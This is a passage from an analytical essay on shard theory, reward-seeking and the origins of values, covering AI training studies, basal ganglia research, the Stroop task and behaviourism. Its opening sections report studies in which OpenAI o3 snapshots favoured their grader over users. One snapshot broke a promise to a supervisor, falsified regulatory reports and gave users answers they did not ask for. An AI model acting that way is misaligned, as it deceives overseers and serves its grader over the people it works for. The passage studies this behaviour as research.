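A method for separating motives came the next year. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, the grader being the automated process that scores its answers. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure is:

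gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over the users'. The two sets of preferences must conflict, because when the team changed the models' beliefs about only one party in early trials, the models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The team also kept the preferences out of the prompt, where a model might recognise a test and choose whatever it thought would look good.

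They tried the method on models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, while gaps between other parties changed little. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

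The most striking result came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its work only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

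A policy that only repeated rewarded behaviour would not be expected to change when it learned something new about its grader. The result therefore counts against a simple reading of Turner's claim, that training leaves habits unrelated to reward. The model that broke its promise still doesn't meet his conditions for a reward optimiser, because it was completing the task and didn't interfere with the reward signal. One transcript comes closer to his example of choosing reward with no pizza. A user asked for an odd number, metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. The team chose that transcript as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

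Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that can vary with the situation. Most of their tests involved coding, but in a second test of honesty, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, the late snapshot was also much more sensitive than the early one to beliefs about the grader. Their method cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for itself from one that values it as a means to something else. It also doesn't examine the model's internals, so it cannot show whether a separate circuit is responsible. If training reinforced a disposition to please graders, and that disposition became active in situations resembling training, it would fit Pope and Turner's definition of a shard quite well. Turner now allows that reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking shards.

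### Varied rewards

Millidge expected advanced agents to learn from rewards for many different kinds of objective. According to shard theory, such training should leave them with many separate values. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a theoretical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In contrast to shard theory, it predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

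This agrees with the toy model in *Physics of RL*. In that model, as Puria (2026) summarises it in *Puria's Shortform*, a well-rewarded behaviour strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of rival motivations, and the effect spreads to other tasks in proportion to their similarity. How far it spreads therefore depends on which tasks a network treats as similar. Many local motivations can survive side by side if reinforcement spreads only to closely related tasks, but one of them can take over if it spreads widely.

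A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In a small simulated policy, traits that correlated with reward became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If training raises the share of right answers from 50% to 75% and changes nothing else, the share of all answers that include this reasoning rises from 60% to 70%, whether or not the reasoning helped.

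Neither the prediction about varied training nor the o3 results can establish how many values a model ends up with. The o3 snapshots came from successive stages of one run, so they show a change over time, not the effect of more varied training. A direct test would hold computation fixed, vary the number of environments, and measure reward-seeking and how separable the network is. The result may depend on whether the agent can recognise a common source behind its rewards. The maze network had only cheese and corners as cues, whereas a language model that has read about graders can treat a programming exercise and a safety test as the same kind of situation.

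## Evidence from the brain and from human values

### Competition in the basal ganglia

Millidge expected advanced AI to work roughly like brains, so in a footnote to *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* he asked whether anything like competing shards exists in the brain. His main candidate was the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that help select actions. They form a loop with the cortex, receiving signals from it and sending signals back through the thalamus, a relay station.

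By default, the output of the basal ganglia inhibits the thalamus. In the classic account, two pathways adjust this inhibition. The direct or "Go" pathway suppresses the output, which releases the thalamus and promotes movement. The indirect or "No-Go" pathway reaches the same output through extra steps and, overall, increases the inhibition of the thalamus. Millidge thought this opposition pointed to some competition of the kind shard theory describes.

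The basal ganglia also learn from reward. Many dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Millidge had come to doubt the textbook view that the basal ganglia use this signal for temporal-difference learning, a model-free method. He noted that many algorithms, including policy gradients, fit the dopamine data, and that dopamine neurons seem to represent several reward functions instead of one.

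The Go and No-Go account has held up only in part. Graybiel (2025), in *Surprises From the Basal Ganglia*, reviewed nearly forty years of work on it and kept the basic design of paired pathways, but with large corrections. In mice, neurons of both pathways can be active at once, as though cooperating, and learning can reverse their effects. A second pair of pathways, which acts on the dopamine neurons, has the opposite effects on movement. Stimulating its direct pathway makes mice move less, and stimulating its indirect pathway makes them move more. Graybiel suggests, as a working hypothesis, that this second pair keeps the first in balance.

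*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why the two opposing pathways are active together, based on how their neurons learn. A rise in dopamine strengthens the inputs to active Go neurons, and a fall strengthens the inputs to active No-Go neurons. Suppose an animal goes left and the result is bad. In the usual model, the No-Go neurons active at that moment are the ones that suppress going right. The fall in dopamine strengthens their inputs, so the animal becomes less likely to go right and more likely to go left again.

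The problem disappears if choosing an action activates both the Go and the No-Go neurons for that same action. If G and N are the activity of an action's Go and No-Go neurons, then in the simplest version of the model:

score of the action = G − N

change in the score = constant × change in dopamine × (G + N)

For example, if G is 2 and N is 1, the score is 1. Adding 3 to both leaves the score at 1 but raises the sum from 3 to 9, so the animal learns three times as much about the action it has just chosen. Recordings from animals behaving spontaneously supported the prediction that the two sets of neurons for a chosen action are active together.

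In this model, each action has Go neurons that promote it and No-Go neurons that suppress it, and actions compete on the resulting scores. The Go and No-Go neurons are therefore not rival shards. The competition resembles the softmax in Millidge's hypothesis, which does not require separate circuits. The basal ganglia could be the brain's version of the softmax, and the cortex that feeds them could still be one big circuit.

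The competition seems to extend beyond movement. In *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, Cho, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) inhibited each pathway while mice weighed evidence for a choice. Inhibiting the two pathways pushed decision-related activity in the recorded frontal area in opposite directions. Contrary to the classic account, it did not have opposite effects on overall activity there.

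### Choosing an action and carrying it out

Millidge also pointed to evidence against the idea that each shard promotes an action all the way to the muscles. As he understood it, the basal ganglia mostly choose an action and leave the motor cortex, or specialised structures below the cortex, to carry it out. He knew of proposals that behaviours also compete in the motor cortex, but did not think they compete there as much. A brain organised like this would resemble the two-stage network of his input-space alternative.

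Other neuroscientists divide the work among brain regions differently. *Turning decisions into actions*, a commentary published in the same month as Millidge's essay, describes recordings in which the part of the basal ganglia under study mainly signalled urgency. The researchers who made the recordings suggested that candidate actions compete in the premotor and motor cortex. While the animal deliberates, the competition is weak and several candidates can coexist. As urgency rises, one of them wins and develops into a movement.

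The basal ganglia also seem to be involved in carrying out actions. Ruan and Yin (2026), in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, changed the activity of the main output nucleus while animals were reaching. Pausing its activity for 12.5 milliseconds was enough to abort the movement. A burst of activity of the same length sped up the movement and changed its path, but left the sequence of movements intact.

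This weakens Millidge's reason for favouring a two-stage brain, and competition in the motor cortex would be expected if shards worked in output space. But it does not support the claim that shards are separate. According to the commentary, deliberation and the control of movement are two modes of the same recurrent network, so candidate actions can evidently compete without each having its own circuit.

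### The Stroop task

Millidge's behavioural example was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink, because they have to suppress the urge to read it. In John Stroop's original experiments, daily practice reduced this effect but never quite removed it. Millidge took the task as evidence that several behaviours can be active at once and that suppressing one takes effort.

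Millidge did not think the Stroop effect settled the matter. A brain without shards could show the same conflict if it combined amortised responses, which are fast and learned, with slower, iterative inference. Reading the word would be the amortised response, naming the ink would take deliberate control, and the two would sometimes produce different answers. The delay shows that at least two processes compete, but not whether they are two learned habits or a habit and a deliberate plan.

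It is also unclear where the conflict arises. The words "red" and "blue" might compete as responses, which would fit shards in output space, or their meanings might compete earlier, which would fit Millidge's perceptual shards. Parris, Hasshim and colleagues (2021), in *The loci of Stroop effects*, concluded that existing methods cannot cleanly separate these possibilities. *The Stroop legacy*, a later review, concludes with more confidence that both kinds of conflict contribute.

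Parris and colleagues found stronger evidence for a different kind of conflict, which they call task conflict. The word "table", which names no colour, slows people down more than a row of x's does, and so does the invented but pronounceable "fanit". Anything that looks like a word seems to trigger the whole process of reading, which then interferes with naming colours. This conflict appears earlier than the others and follows a different course as children develop. It looks more like a shard than anything else in the Stroop literature, since a familiar context activates a whole learned routine that the person does not want. Still, the evidence concerns one heavily practised skill, and we can learn little about values from it.

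### Did shard theory reinvent behaviourism?

In another footnote, Millidge joked that shard theorists were reinventing behaviourism, "except this time programming agents for which it is true". Behaviourists explain what people and animals do by their history of reward and punishment, not by their inner thoughts. In their accounts, as in Turner's, an animal repeats what was followed by reward rather than pursuing reward itself. Millidge suggested repeating some classic conditioning experiments with artificial agents.

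Turner replied that behaviourism was wrong and importantly different from shard theory. Someone who touches a hot stove will usually avoid stoves afterwards, and a behaviourist would say that the punishment had made touching them less likely. Turner thought this left out the crucial step. In his account, the pain triggers credit assignment, which works on the person's mental state and weakens the thoughts and decisions it identifies as the cause. If the person had somehow been convinced that they were getting on a bicycle when they touched the stove, they would become averse to cycling rather than to stoves.

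Policy-gradient updates partly support his view. If the juice detector in the earlier example fires at a tin of paint and the agent happens to get a reward, the agent will become keener on juice, because only the network's internal state enters the update. But the update doesn't identify which thought led to the reward, so it can also strengthen unrelated thoughts.

Another commenter objected that Turner's description did not fit all behaviourists, and quoted an animal trainer in the behaviourist tradition who pays close attention to what her animals have understood. In one example, a mare knows that moving her ears somehow earns grain, and tries one position after another until she finds the right one. The trainer also describes dolphins that were rewarded only for doing something new and soon began to invent tricks.

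Turner had noted that radical behaviourism, which counts thoughts as a kind of behaviour, comes closer to his view. According to *Technological Tactics of an Avian Assassin* (2025), a post on the blog of ABAI, an association of behaviour analysts, radical behaviourists do not deny private events such as thoughts and feelings, but treat them as things to be explained and not as causes of what people do. In shard theory, however, thoughts do cause behaviour. Millidge's comparison is therefore a fair description of how reward works, but not of what reward acts on.

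In *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024), a writer called ErisApprentice argued that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory does not address top-down influences on behaviour. Millidge had already tried to add such influences to the theory.

### How a person might come to value honesty

In April 2023 Millidge published a long essay on what he called the computational anatomy of human values. He warned that it was speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. He began by observing that people do not behave as if they were maximising a utility function. Their values contradict each other, change with the situation, and can shift during a conversation. His explanation has several stages, which a child learning to value honesty can illustrate.

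The first stage is close to shard theory. Model-free learning in the basal ganglia gives the child a set of habits that have worked before. Perhaps her mother hugs her when she admits to breaking a cup, while a teacher scolds her for a similar confession. She then learns two shards, owning up at home and keeping quiet at school, neither of which is the value of honesty.

Meanwhile, her cortex is learning to predict what she sees and hears, including what people say. She hears stories about liars, and she hears adults praise people for telling the truth. To predict such talk well, she needs a concept of honesty, which her brain places close to related concepts such as trust. Millidge compares this to how a language model learns. This learning requires no reward, and at this point the child can tell what other people would call honest without caring about honesty herself.

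A person starts to care about honesty when a learned reward model, which Millidge places in the brain's dopamine system, attaches value to the concept. People tend to approve of her when she acts in ways they call good, and "honest" is close to "good" in her mind, so value spreads from "good" to "honest". The same process can mislead her. Suppose the reward model values "good" at 1, "honest" at 0.8 and "blunt" at 0.2. If she keeps hearing people praise "blunt, honest" politicians, the two concepts will move closer together, and the value of "blunt" might rise to 0.6 even though nobody has rewarded her for being blunt. Millidge thinks propaganda works this way, and that the same process explains why people's views on logically unrelated political issues tend to correlate.

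The value can then affect what she does in two ways. First, she can ask herself what an honest person would do and let her world model answer, much as a user prompts a language model. Millidge believes the prefrontal cortex learns to plan like this, especially when hunger, pain and other basic drives are not pressing. Second, the cortex sends signals back to the dopamine system, so honest thoughts can become rewarding in themselves. Over time this trains habits of thought, which he calls cognitive shards.

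Millidge kept the idea that reward leaves people with many cached habits that can conflict. For example, an adult who values honesty may still lie to her boss because an old habit of keeping quiet at school takes over. But he changed the account of where values come from. In his version, people get the concept of honesty from prediction and culture, and reward only makes them act on it. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard requires past reinforcement, so it excludes the concept itself.

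He also called shard theory's emphasis on behavioural shards "highly misguided", because he thought the important shards govern thinking. That seems unfair to Turner, who had made the same point in his reply about the stove. The more important difference is over whether shards can be separated. Millidge expected people who learn to think in line with their values to develop a "highly entangled" style of thought. If he is right, honesty would affect too much of a person's thinking for anyone to isolate an honesty-shard, and the evidence from humans would support the one-big-circuit view for the values that matter most.

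### Words and older drives

One reader doubted that words are so central to human values, because a word can have two meanings of which a person values only one, and because some people struggle to put their values into words. Millidge conceded the point about words themselves, but said that by "linguistic" he had meant abstract concepts in the cortex. He thought language shapes these concepts and mostly matches them. This clarification makes his account more plausible but less distinctive, since few people would deny that honesty is an abstract concept.

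Another objection was that Millidge had understated the role of older drives. Evolution had to make people seek mates and status as well as food and water, and a well-fed person still wants mates and status. One commenter added that many ancient processes in the body still supply reward signals, and worried that the values people put into words may simply be the ones that spread well. Millidge agreed that status is directly rewarding, but replied that culture determines what earns it, so the same drive can make people honest in one society and boastful in another.

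That reply is reasonable, but it gives innate drives a larger role than the essay did. If the child became honest because honesty earned approval, her value depends on an innate liking for approval as well as on the stories she heard. An AI trained on the same stories would learn the concept of honesty but wouldn't have the innate liking for approval. Millidge thought this might be an advantage, since he blamed innate drives for much of what is dangerous in people. He was less sure that training could make an AI care about the concept.

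### Are values just useful habits?

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, Millidge again traced values to two sources, innate drives and learning from culture, and argued that culture supplies far more information than reward does. He also proposed a reason why cultures teach the values they do. Groups that cooperate outcompete groups that do not, so societies develop rules that protect cooperation and pass them on.

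On this view, a rule such as "thou shalt not steal" is a shortcut. Stealing usually provokes retaliation, and people don't have time to work out the exceptions. An agent with unlimited computing power could calculate exactly when stealing would benefit it, and Millidge thought such an agent would have no values in the usual sense. He described values as amortised, in contrast to this direct calculation.

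A commenter replied that this use of "amortised" conflates two distinctions. The first is between caring about something for its own sake and doing it because it serves another goal. The second applies only to things people do for another goal, and is between doing them out of habit, having worked out long ago that they were useful, and working that out again each time. The commenter would call only the habit amortised.

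Such habits are easy to drop. The commenter learned as a child to ask their parents for lifts, but stopped once this no longer helped. People change how they walk as soon as they put on high heels. Someone who is loyal to a friend only out of useful habit will betray the friend once they realize that betrayal would benefit them, perhaps a little later than someone who calculates every time. The commenter cared about neither kind of loyalty, and wanted real friendship to survive into the distant future.

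In his reply, Millidge agreed with another of the commenter's points, that competition does not reliably produce goodness, but he kept using the term "amortised values". The objection is a good one, and it also applies to his reading of shard theory. "Cached behaviour" describes how an agent comes to act without searching for a plan, but not whether the agent would keep acting that way after noticing that the behaviour no longer benefited it.

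The commenter's scheme has a weakness, however. They also described the first distinction as being between what evolution worked out and what a person works out within a lifetime, and the child in Millidge's earlier account fits neither category. She learned to value honesty during her own life, at first because it brought approval. But if the reward model now assigns value to honesty directly, she may tell the truth even when she is sure that nobody would catch her lying. A reader of the 2023 essay had described his own integrity in this way, as something that began with social drives and became more than a means to an end.
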